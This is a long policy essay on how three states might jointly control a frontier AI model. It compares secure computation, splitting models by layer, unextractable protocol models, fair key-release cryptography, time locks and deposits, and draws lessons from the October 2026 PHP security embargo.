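ENSI would hide B's questions from A but give B no control over the weights, because A's server has to hold them unencrypted. Leaving the weights unencrypted also makes them fast to apply. Multiplying by them took less than seven seconds of the 16 minutes, while multiplying encrypted numbers by each other took almost 14 minutes. To share control, the states would have to encrypt the weights too, under a key that no state held alone, and all of the model's multiplications would then be the slower kind, between encrypted numbers.

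### The distance to a frontier model

Most of the models that researchers have tested under cryptography are dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. According to Das and colleagues, the largest dense model that anyone has run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a size Sigma reached in 2024. A newer system, CryptoMoE, ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. Another system ran a model with 70 billion parameters but encrypted only part of the computation. The largest public models have more than a trillion parameters. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review from November, reports that most tests of cryptographic methods still stop at models about the size of BERT.

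Das and colleagues extended the published measurements to larger models to estimate how long a single token would take.

| Method | Existing systems, 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer (Sigma) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three holders (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, MPC with homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
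| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

These numbers are only rough estimates, because extrapolating from 13 to 405 billion parameters is risky and the methods make different assumptions. Without cryptography, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Even the fastest method in the table is thousands of times slower, and its times leave out the dealer's random material. For a single token from a model of that size, the material would amount to about 1.4 terabytes and take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network.

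At six minutes per token, generating a million tokens one after another would take about eleven years. Drug design and AI research both require a great many tokens. At current speeds, MPC might suit a much smaller model, or occasional questions with one-word answers, such as whether a document describes a banned experiment.

The slowness also makes cheating more rewarding. If A kept an ordinary copy of a 70-billion-parameter model from before the weights were split, that copy would do in an hour what the shared version would take several months to do. A could therefore gain a larger head start over the other two states by breaking this agreement than by breaking one that let all three run the model at full speed.

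Giving each party whole layers of the model, instead of shares of every weight, adds less overhead but protects the weights less.

### Two can steal and one can stop

Better chips and protocols may reduce this overhead, but they would not remove the danger of collusion. Under PUMA's arrangement, A and B can combine their shares at any time and each get a full copy of the model. C would see nothing unusual, because they could do this on a separate computer while the shared service ran as before. Checks against false numbers would not help, since A and B would not need to send any. If A and B are military allies, C has to trust them not to collude.

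Yet all three states must take part in each multiplication, so any one of them can stop the service. Two states are enough to steal the weights, but three are needed to use them, whereas a split key has a single threshold for both, which the parties can raise or lower. C may value its veto, but A and B each have one too. As with the licences, a state could refuse at the moment that hurt a rival most. If an answer was meant for everyone, a state could also leave once it had its own copy, before the others got theirs.

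If C left permanently, A and B could most easily carry on by pooling their shares and running the model normally. Being able to do this would at least protect them against accidents. If C lost its shares in a fire, A and B would still have copies of all of them, whereas the cryptographers' association could not count its votes after a trustee lost one part of a key. Larger groups can use protocols that keep working when a few members are absent, although a group of three has little room for this.

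### What the answers give away

MPC protects the weights while the model runs, but B still receives ordinary answers. B could collect these answers and train its own model to imitate them, and then it would no longer need A's or C's consent. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA does not defend against attacks that use a model's outputs.

How much B would gain is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that imitators mostly pick up a model's style and seldom its knowledge or abilities. This is somewhat reassuring for A, but the finding is old by the field's standards. A model's answers can also expose parts of its weights. Zhou and colleagues describe how researchers recovered one layer of some of OpenAI's commercial models by sending queries that cost less than $20. Providers then restricted the features that made this possible, and one layer is only a small part of a model.

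For now, MPC is slow enough to give A some protection against imitation. At FuseFSS's speed, B would need more than three years to collect ten million tokens of answers one after another. Faster protocols would make the shared model more useful but also easier to copy, so the states would eventually need to agree to limit the number of questions.

They would also have to agree on who may ask what, because the protocol itself doesn't restrict questions. A and C can't refuse B's dangerous questions if they can't read them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such private access could make abuse harder to prevent. They suggest checking users' identities, limiting how often each user can ask, and inspecting answers as they leave the system. But whoever inspected B's answers would learn much of what B wanted to hide. Without an inspector, B could use the model, running partly on A's own machines,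 to look for flaws in A's software.

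## Dividing the model itself among the parties

A, B and C could run a shared model much faster if each held some of its layers as readable numbers. A layer is one step in the model's calculation. It combines a list of numbers with its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. Suppose the model has 30 layers, and A holds the first ten, B the next ten and C the last ten. A turns a question into numbers, runs its layers and sends the resulting list to B. B runs its layers and sends a new list to C, which works out the first token of the answer and returns it to A. They repeat this process for every further token, so no state can get an answer without the other two.

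Little information has to cross a border. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the list contains 2,048 numbers for each token, or about eight kilobytes. Larger models pass longer lists, but communication takes up a smaller part of the total time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that if the lists become twice as long, the machines send twice as much data but do about four times as much arithmetic. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) reports that Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over many people's computers, has reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Even the fastest MPC method would probably be hundreds of times slower, though it would hide every weight from everyone.

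*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposed dividing models in this way as an alternative to secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, which were too slow for training large networks. In its simplest example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Neither can use the model alone, but Alice could try to train a replacement for Bob's part. How well the split protects the model depends on how difficult that would be.

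### The cost of replacing a missing part

Martic and colleagues measured the protection by comparing two costs:

difficulty of completion = cost of retraining the missing part ÷ cost of training the whole model

A score of 0 means the split gives no protection, and a score of 1 means the party might as well train a new model from scratch. The measure assumes that this party has all the original training data, or the game in which the model learned. This assumption is cautious, because if C had contributed secret data to the training without sharing it with the others, A and B might find the model harder to rebuild.

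The experiments covered two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three programs that had learned to play Atari games or act in a simulated 3D world. The researchers removed part of each trained model and measured how hard it was to restore its full performance.

| Model | Missing part | Cost of full recovery (training from scratch = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | Various layers | 0.39–0.44 |
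| ResNet50 (images) | Various layers | 0.34–0.36 |
| A3C (games) | First layer | 0.92 |
| A3C (games) | Value head | 0.11 |
| Rainbow (games) | Various layers | About 0.70 |
| Rainbow, with the trained program's stored experience | Various layers | 0.39–0.52 |
| IMPALA (games) | Various layers | 0.39–0.51 |

The type and position of the missing weights mattered a good deal, but their number made little difference. A3C's value head estimates how well the game is going but does not choose moves, so losing it does little harm. But everything A3C sees has to pass through its first layer.

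Recovery also took much less training when it could draw on the trained Rainbow's stored experience. A game-playing program learns from its own games, and a party with only part of the program can't play well enough to produce the same experience. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it learns from a fixed collection of photographs that anyone can reuse. States that had used a model together for months would probably all have records of its work, so the lower figures seem the better guide for them.

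ResNet50 was easier to complete than AlexNet. Modern language models, like ResNet50, have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer is missing, the later ones still receive much of their usual input.

Recovering most of the performance often took even less compute. Getting ResNet50 back to 90% of its original performance took 2% to 15% of the original training compute in most cases. If the original training had taken 100 days, someone with the same computers could have a somewhat worse copy in two to fifteen days and one with full performance in about five weeks.

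Even these figures may make splitting look safer than it is. The researchers tried particular ways of replacing the missing parts, and someone may find an easier one, so the results are only upper bounds on the difficulty. They advised taking their overall figure of about 40% "with a grain of salt". The experiments are also eight years old and did not include a language model.

Whether 40% is enough to deter a state from completing the model alone depends on the state's resources. If the shared model cost $3 billion to train, with each of the three states paying $1 billion, completing a copy would cost a state another $1.2 billion. A and B might consider this a fair price for a copy that nobody else could restrict, but C would struggle to find the chips. Splitting the model therefore restrains C most, even though C poses the least threat to the others.

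The training needed to replace missing layers also limits how long a veto lasts. If C withdrew its layers after a 100-day training run, A and B could replace them in about 40 days. That weakens C's bargaining position, but a fire in C's data centre would not permanently destroy the model.

### An incomplete model can still be useful

A and B might not need to replace all of C's layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) found that language models can lose a substantial share of their deepest layers, those nearest the output, and still do almost as well on question-answering tests, with at most a little further training. If C held those layers, A and B could get many of their questions answered without C.

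Newer evidence is more encouraging for C. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested an instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 blocks of layers. With two blocks removed, the model kept 43% of its original score for following instructions and only 6% for producing structured output, such as data in a format that other programs can read. It could no longer call other software at all. AI research and the search for software flaws depend heavily on such abilities, so a model that still passes a quiz might be useless to A and B for the work they care about. But developers usually repair this kind of damage with a short round of further training, so the losses may not last.

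Before agreeing to the division, C would want to know how much the others needed its layers. The most direct test would be to try to complete the model without them, but whoever succeeded would have a full copy. The states would probably have to experiment on smaller models and hope that the results carried over. Research on missing layers suggests that they might not, since the damage from removing layers varies widely with the model and the task.

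### Parts that no longer fit together

A divided model is also vulnerable to anyone who collects its parts over time. This is a serious problem for companies that want strangers to train a model together over the internet. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposed that each participant should hold a small part of the model and earn the right to query it in proportion to the computing power they contribute. In the three-state case, this rule would give A the largest share and C the smallest. But people would have little reason to contribute if someone could extract the finished model and run it more cheaply in a single data centre. Long therefore set the goal that no participant or group should be able to extract a usable model with less computing power than training one from scratch would take.

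Long and colleagues later designed "unextractable protocol models" to work towards this goal. At regular intervals, neighbouring participants change their parts of the model in ways that cancel out. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 2 and the next by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The neighbours pick a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6, so together they still multiply by 6.

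At the next change they pick 4, and their weights become 40 and 0.15. The product is still 6. But someone who copied the first part before this change and the second part after it would have 10 and 0.15, whose product is 1.5.

In a real model, a large table of random numbers replaces the 5 or the 4. For Llama 3.2 1B, this table has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which is far too many numbers to guess. Long and colleagues favour tables that rotate or reflect the list of numbers without stretching it, because repeated stretching makes rounding errors build up.

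In tests on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, both models predicted text practically as well after 10,000 changes as before. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes take only about three and a half days, but the method keeps a more precise copy of the weights on disk, and the paper's error analysis implies that even a year of changes would cause very little drift. For the Llama model, changing the parts every 30 seconds added about 3% to the waiting time, 10% to the GPU memory and 0.1% to the traffic.

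The same method works during training, where it increased training time by 1.6%. Three sizes of GPT-2 learned just as well with it as without it. If the states trained the model in separate parts from the beginning, none of them would have a complete copy left over from before the split. However, C would need its own computers to keep its part from A.

To test how much protection the changes give, Long and colleagues assembled a complete Llama model from mismatched parts. It predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Training it to roughly the level of Meta's original took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. Reaching a somewhat higher level took about 80%.

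These results are better than most of those from 2018, but they still fall short of the goal Long had set. They also cover only the attacks the researchers tried. The paper mentions another attack that would reduce the cost almost to zero, although Long and colleagues consider it impractical and easy to guard against. All the tests ran on single machines that simulated the participants.

### A crowd of strangers and a group of three

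The scheme relies on having many participants. Long and colleagues assume that most are honest and that an attacker controls between 0.001% and 1% of the computing power. The network assigns parts at random, so an attacker would have to be lucky many times within a short period.

Suppose a model has ten parts, three computers hold each part, and the network reassigns the parts at every change. Under the formula, someone with 1% of the computers would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of collecting a matching set within a year, while someone with half of the computers would have a 98% chance of doing so within a minute and a half.

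A might well supply half of the computers in a three-state arrangement, so the states could not assign the parts at random and would have to settle permanently who holds which layers. A would then never normally receive B's or C's layers, but the regular changes would also be much less useful to the states. The changes would still help against thieves, because if a spy copied B's part in March and C's part in June, the two would not fit together where they meet.

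The changes would not stop A and B from pooling their layers, because layers in use together already fit. The two would lack only C's part. The 60% figure would not apply to them, since it comes from a set in which none of the parts match. The resources they would need would depend on how hard C's part is to replace, and the 2018 work is still the best evidence on that. A state that stays in the arrangement also takes part in every change at its own border, so those changes hide nothing from it.

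Even where the 60% figure applies, it should be more reassuring to volunteers than to states. Long and colleagues think that repeating just 10% of a large model's training would probably be too expensive for individual attackers or groups of them, which is plausible if each has only a few graphics cards. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network for training over the internet was about 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre. If such a network spent 100 days training a model, a state with one such data centre could do 60% of that work in about five hours.

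The model that A, B and C shared would be far larger, but A already has a data centre that can train such models. After a 100-day run, it would need 60 more days.

Epoch AI estimated that the internet networks were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but did not expect them to catch up this decade. Pluralis, the company where Long works, lists three public training runs in *What is Agora?*, with models of 7.5 billion parameters in September 2025, 8 billion in May 2026 and 13 billion in September 2026. Each device held one part of the model. The paper on unextractable models is not among the four that the company names as the foundations of its system. The runs are good evidence that strangers can train a divided model together, but they do not test whether those strangers could be kept from assembling the whole model.

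### What the neighbours can see and change

Splitting the model does little to keep questions private. In the three-state case, A holds the first layers, so it would receive B's questions as plain text. C would see only lists of numbers, but it might be able to recover the questions from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) found that an attacker could reconstruct 73% of test inputs exactly from the numbers in a model's last layer. Even reconstructions with a few mistakes can expose names or financial figures. B would therefore have to assume that both partners could read whatever it asked about its weapons or software.

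The states would at least know when the others were using the shared model. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that an AI company might therefore share control with an outsider to prove that it was complying with a law or norm. B and C could monitor A in a similar way, as long as A had not completed a private copy.

As under MPC, each state could also corrupt the answers. Long described checking other participants' calculations as a core problem for any such network, because the check has to take much less computation than the original calculation. A volunteer network can give the same part to several computers and compare their results. If A and B kept a copy of C's layers to check C's work, they would have the whole model between them.

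Spare copies create the same difficulty when a participant leaves. A volunteer network with many copies of each part can keep running without any one member, and Long worried that nobody would be able to shut it down, which he called the "No-Off Problem". If there were only one copy of each part, any one of A, B and C could stop the model by withdrawing its part.

Long and colleagues also warn that their method prevents people from inspecting a model's weights, which rules out some safety tests. The three states could still test a divided model by asking it questions. But if they suspected a hidden flaw and wanted researchers to examine all its weights together, they would have to trust those researchers with a complete copy.

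## Releasing to everyone at the same moment

Instead of running one model together, A, B and C could each have their own copy, as long as all three got it at the same moment. Each state can store an encrypted copy in advance, so only the key has to arrive at the same moment. Suppose the key is split into three shares, one per state, and all three are needed to open the file. On the agreed day, one state has to send its share first. If A and B send theirs, C can combine them with its own and open the model without sending its share to A or B.

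Sending the shares in smaller pieces, or in a cleverer order, doesn't remove the problem. Cryptographers have worked on it since the early 1980s, and in 1986 one of them proved that parties who only exchange messages cannot solve it in general if half or more of them may cheat.

### Three promises a protocol can make

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) defines a protocol as fair if either everyone receives the output or no one does. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) places fairness between a weaker guarantee, security with abort, and a stronger one, full security. Under security with abort, C may learn the key and then leave A and B with nothing, although it learns nothing else about their secrets. Under fairness, C can still quit, but only before it has learned anything. Under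 full security, C cannot stop A and B from getting the key.

If a majority of the states are honest, they can have the strongest of these. Cohen and colleagues explain the usual method, in which the parties first compute shares of the result instead of the result itself, and any majority can then combine them. If C leaves during the computation, its one share is useless alone, and if it leaves afterwards, A and B can still combine their two shares.

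When two of the three parties may be colluding, or when there are only two parties, protocols normally provide only security with abort.

### Why somebody always learns enough first

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved the result for a very small task, tossing a coin by telephone. In one simple method, B chooses heads or tails and sends A the choice in a sealed form that B cannot change later. A then announces its own choice, and B unseals its choice. If the two match, the coin counts as heads, and otherwise as tails.

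Neither state can predict the other's choice, but B knows the result as soon as A speaks, while A has to wait for B to unseal its choice. If B wants heads and sees tails, it can hang up and claim the line failed. A then has to toss a coin by itself, which comes up heads half the time, so B gets heads in three cases out of four instead of two. If A instead refused to accept any result after a broken call, B could cancel every toss it lost.

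Adding rounds reduces B's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Before the first message, A and B know nothing about each other's random choices, so if each had to name a result then, they would agree about half the time. At the end they always agree. A protocol of r rounds, with one message each way per round, has 2r messages. Together these raise the chance of agreement from one half to 1, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. The side that receives that message knows more about the final result than the other side does. It can work out what result it would announce if the call ended now, and hang up if it doesn't like that result.

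Cleve turned this into a proof by listing 4r + 1 possible cheats. One quits at the start. Each of the others behaves honestly up to a particular round, checks which way the coin is leaning, and then quits either at once or one step later. Averaged over the whole list, the cheats shift the honest party's coin by a fixed amount, so at least one of them must shift it by that much. If honest parties always agree, the shift is at least

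1 / (8r + 2)

In a 10-round coin toss, some cheat can move the odds from 50% to at least 51.2%, and in a 1,000-round toss to at least 50.01%. Moran, Naor and Segev point out in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that the cheat only has to run the honest program and decide when to stop, so better encryption doesn't prevent this.

Cleve extended the theorem to larger groups by treating a group as two players, each made up of half its members. For A, B and C, the danger is that two of the states act together.

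Cleve's theorem about coin flips also applies to exchanging secrets. If A and B could swap one random bit each with perfect fairness, they could count matching bits as heads and differing bits as tails, which would give them the fair coin that Cleve ruled out.

### How much fairness is left

Gordon and colleagues showed that two parties who distrust each other can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness. For two decades, most cryptographers had taken Cleve's theorem to rule this out. One example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

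Suppose A and B want to compare two secret numbers between 1 and 6, such as rough grades for how many chips each has. The protocol runs for six rounds, and each state learns the answer in the round that matches its number. Say A has 3 and B has 5. In round 3, A learns that its number is not the larger one. If A quits in round 4, B has not yet received an answer, so it assumes that A's number was 4 and makes the comparison itself. It correctly concludes that A's number is not larger than 5. If B's number were low enough for this assumption to give the wrong result, B would have received its answer in an earlier round.

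The method needs one round for every possible number, so it works only if the numbers come from a fairly short list. Whether it works also depends on the kind of question. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) identifies which yes-or-no questions two parties can answer fairly. The states could use such protocols to compare their chips or test scores, but the paper's results don't cover releasing a key to a model, because the key isn't the answer to a yes-or-no question.

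Other researchers accepted a small amount of unfairness and tried to shrink it. An early protocol tossed many coins and took the majority result. A quitter can spoil only one coin, which matters only if the vote is very close, so its advantage over r rounds is proportional to 1/√r. Moran and colleagues reduced the advantage to about 1/(4r), which is roughly twice Cleve's minimum. Their protocol has a secret round that neither party can recognise. The messages reveal nothing about the result before that round, and the result is fixed after it, so a cheat gains only by quitting at exactly that point. *Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) describes a later protocol for three parties that comes close to the same rate even if two of them cheat together.

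*Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) extends this kind of guarantee from coin flipping to many other tasks. A protocol meets the paper's definition if nobody can distinguish it from a perfectly fair one with an advantage of more than 1/p, where the parties choose p. Two parties can achieve this for any task in which at least one of them has a reasonably small set of possible inputs or outputs.

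Partial fairness requires far more rounds in larger groups. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2018) covers groups in which fewer than two thirds of the members are corrupt. It adds nothing for three states, because two cheats out of three is exactly two thirds, but it does apply to five states with three cheats. If each of the five contributes a single yes or no, and they accept an advantage of one in ten, the paper's formula allows for about 11 trillion rounds, which would take about 350 years at a thousand rounds a second.

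A 256-bit key also has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for these methods. Moran and colleagues report that Gordon and Katz found a task with very large sets of inputs and outputs for which, under a strong cryptographic assumption, no protocol can push the advantage below one half. So the later results are real progress on fairness, but states that want to exchange keys still need something besides messages.

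### Someone to settle disputes

All three states could send their shares to a trusted third party, which would check them and send the complete key to everyone at once. Cryptographers define fairness by comparison with such a party, one that nobody can corrupt, but a real third party would have the same weaknesses as any other custodian.

In 1997, N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed involving the third party only when something goes wrong. Suppose A and C have each trained a model that the other wants, and they agree to swap keys. Each first gives the other a sealed copy of its key that only the third party can open, with a proof that the right key is inside. They then send each other the real keys. If C receives A's key and sends nothing back, A takes C's sealed copy to the third party, which opens it after checking that A has kept to the agreement.

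If both states keep to the deal, the third party never learns that a swap took place. The arrangement also discourages cheating, because C gains nothing by withholding its key if A can get it anyway. But A must be able to reach the third party during a dispute between governments, and the third party must be willing to act. If it hesitated for a few days, C would have a head start of that length. If it secretly sided with C, it could open A's sealed key before C had given up anything.

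The proof also shows only that the sealed key opens a particular file, not that the file contains A's best model.

### One bit at a time

Without an outsider, A and C could release their keys gradually, taking turns to send one bit and prove that it is genuine. If one stops, it is at most one bit ahead. Both can then find the missing bits by trying every combination, and the one that is one bit behind has twice as many to try. Gordon and colleagues say gradual release aims to let both sides reach the output with a "similar" amount of work, and they class it as only partial fairness.

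Similar amounts of work take similar time only on computers of similar speed. Suppose A can try a trillion keys a second, and C, with a tenth of the computing power, can try 100 billion. Suppose also that A stops as soon as it is one bit ahead.

| Bits A still has to find | Time for A to try every key | Time for C to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 minutes | 6 hours |
| 55 | 10 hours | 8 days |
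| 60 | 13 days | 9 months |
| 64 | 7 months | 12 years |

C always needs twenty times as long as A, because the missing bit doubles its time and its weaker computers multiply that by ten. If both sides are nearly finished, this delays C by only an afternoon. But A chooses when to stop. If it stops with 60 bits to go, it has the other model in under two weeks, while C waits until the following year or close to it. C can't protect itself by stopping first, because even if it quits one bit ahead, it still needs five times as long as A.

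*Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) gets around Cleve's theorem by letting the protocol depend on how long the cheating party can run its computers. This allows the protocol to meet a definition of fairness, but it doesn't speed up C's machines. C would also have to guess how many computers A has, and A has good reason to understate the number.

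### Puzzles that take a set time

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a puzzle that, unlike a search through possible keys, is hard to divide among many machines. The solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no quicker than one.

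For example, start with 2 and square it five times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. The puzzle's maker can find the last number without doing the squarings. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can work out from this that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 30 steps. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, which leaves the same remainder as 2 to the power 2, or 4. In a real puzzle, the number in place of 77 has hundreds of digits and nobody else can factor it, so everyone else has to do every squaring to get the final number, which unlocks a message.

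Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it takes about 80 trillion squarings, and Rivest expected that to take 35 years, even allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. A group led by Simon Peffers finished a few weeks later, using specialised hardware that took only about two months.

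The lock lasted twenty years instead of 35, and it could have been opened sooner, since Fabrot's run took only about three and a half years. Rivest had misjudged how quickly later machines would do the squarings. That mistake is easy to make over decades but less likely over six months. The gap between the two solvers is more worrying for C. Peffers' group was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot, which is about the same ratio as in the key-guessing example. Having many computers doesn't help with a time lock, but having better engineers does, and A probably has better engineers too. In 2000 Dan Boneh and Moni Naor combined such puzzles with gradual release, so that a party who quit early could not profit from having many machines, though it could still profit from having one very fast machine.

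A time lock is also hard to cancel. If the three states stored a model behind a six-month puzzle, and safety tests in the fourth month found something alarming, each state would still have its locked copy and could keep working through the puzzle.

### A key that a network publishes

The drand network offers a time lock that doesn't depend on anyone's computing speed. It is run by the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, and its newest service publishes a fresh random number every three seconds. Each random number is a digital signature on that round's number, which the members can produce only if a threshold of them cooperate. Since 2023 people have been able to encrypt a file so that the signature for a chosen future round will open it. When the network publishes that signature, everyone can open the file, so C can open it as soon as A can.

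The states would in effect be splitting a key among the League's members, with the usual risks of a split key. If enough members colluded, they could sign next year's round today and secretly open the file. If too many left, or the network closed, nobody could ever open it. Neither has happened as far as anyone knows, but people have mostly used the service for things like sealed bids and lotteries. A file that could settle the balance of power would attract much more determined attempts to corrupt the members, and a threshold high enough to prevent ordinary fraud may not stop several governments from corrupting enough of them.

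### Making the quitter pay

If the states cannot prevent someone from leaving early, they might make leaving expensive. Researchers in Warsaw and elsewhere showed in 2014 how to do this with Bitcoin. Each party locks up a deposit before the protocol starts and gets it back if it reveals what it promised by the deadline. Otherwise, the deposit automatically goes to the other parties. The approach needs no custodian, but everyone must be able to see whether each party revealed what it promised.

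In the telephone example, suppose the winner of the toss gets $100 million. If B sees that it has lost, staying on the line earns it nothing, while hanging up gives it a second toss worth $50 million on average. B therefore does better to stay on the line if hanging up would forfeit a deposit of more than $50 million. Deposits work well for gambling, auctions and most commerce, where the prize has a known price.

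With a model, the deposit has to exceed

value of having the model alone − value of sharing it

The states might agree on a payment for a lead of a few weeks, but no payment would be enough for a decisive edge. By definition, the others could no longer catch up with A or resist it, so A could take back the money or do without it. Proposals for states to deposit money or chips as a pledge of good behaviour have the same problem.

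Equal deposits would also be a heavier burden on some states than on others. If each state deposited $10 billion, A might regard the sum as a modest cost of doing business, while C might have pledged most of its defence budget. If C had a 1% chance of missing the deadline because of a power cut or a lost password, it would lose $100 million of its deposit on average, even if it never meant to cheat.

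### How software makers release fixes together

Many organisations already release things at an agreed hour, and this usually works. In software security, the practice is called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in widely used software tells the makers privately, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. Publishing the fix would also help them, because skilled people can work out the flaw from what has changed. The makers therefore share the fix under embargo with the companies that distribute the software, and everyone publishes at the same time.

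Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls the first attempt at simultaneous release on a very large scale. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. He begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had installed the fixes, which the software makers designed so that they didn't point straight to the flaw. A security company accidentally published the details thirteen days after the fixes came out, but by then anyone who had installed them promptly was safe.

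No cryptography forces the members of an embargo to wait, but they have few reasons to cheat. Nearly all of them want the fix to reach users before attackers do, they will have to work together again, and a company gains little from being a few hours ahead. A, B and C would start with much stronger reasons to cheat, so the cases where coordinated disclosure fails are instructive.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

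The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, one of its developers noticed the first signs of a fault in how it handles memory while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit the fault, and the security team could not agree on a fix, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). On 11 August 2026, Calif, a security firm working in an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could use the fault to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August.

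*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the group working to the embargo had grown to close to 100 vendors by October. Moussouris observes that each new party raises the odds of a leak. If each of 100 vendors had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. An embargo among only three governments could also leak, because each government would have to tell many officials, engineers and contractors.

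On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. According to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, Chainguard found the flaw that night with its own tools, a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris writes. Turning a rumour into a working discovery used to take rare expertise, but a good model can now supply much of it, so a secret release date protects less than it did in 2008.

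At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the official reference numbers of two flaws began to circulate online. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces them to a post on the forum Hacker News that also listed the affected versions. The user apparently meant no harm, since *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware) reports that they did not know about the restrictions. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, while distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack.

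Chainguard, a member of the group, then deliberately published repaired versions for anyone to download at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time. Lorenc's reasons were that the flaw was easy to find, that much about it was already public, and that other companies had confirmed seeing attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there had been no confirmed attacks, only people probing. Lorenc also says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

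Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong because somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe doesn't work. I largely agree with that as a rule, but the facts are less one-sided than they looked at the time.

 

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October. These attempts may have failed, so Adermann may still have been right, but Lorenc had more cause for alarm than the PHP Foundation's account suggests.

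Both sides accepted an exception for evidence of active exploitation. The PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early in that case, and Lorenc says that the usual guidelines allow it. They disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, and nobody had the authority to decide for everyone. A, B and C would be in the same position if a rumour spread that one of them had already opened the model. Each would have to judge the rumour quickly and alone, and a state that waited for proof might act too late. An honest state could therefore break the agreement because it believed that another state already had.

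The damage was limited. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Mass exploitation attempts began soon after the release, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged at the end of the month that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The early release was a repair that protected whoever installed it, whereas a state that opened a shared model six hours early would protect only itself. If it used those hours to copy another state's secrets, no later release would undo that.

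### When one state already has the model

All the protocols for fair exchange start with nobody having the result yet, or with each side having something the other lacks. The three states are rarely in either position. State A trained the model in its own data centre, so it can read the weights before any key exists. A perfectly simultaneous release would give B and C the model at the same second and end A's head start on that date, but it would not cancel the months A had already had with the model.

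B and C could offer A something in return, such as money, chips or a model of their own, and the methods above could make that swap fairer. But A would still have its model after selling it. Training the model in separate parts from the beginning would avoid this, but only if nobody assembled the parts early.

### The same date and different computers

Releasing a model to every state on the same date would not give them equal power, even if none had seen it before. The PHP fixes illustrate this on a small scale. Everyone could get them at the same time, but InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to check that they had installed it. Arghire adds that many servers were running outdated versions. An organisation with a large security team could finish installing the fixes while a small one was still looking for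 the right package.

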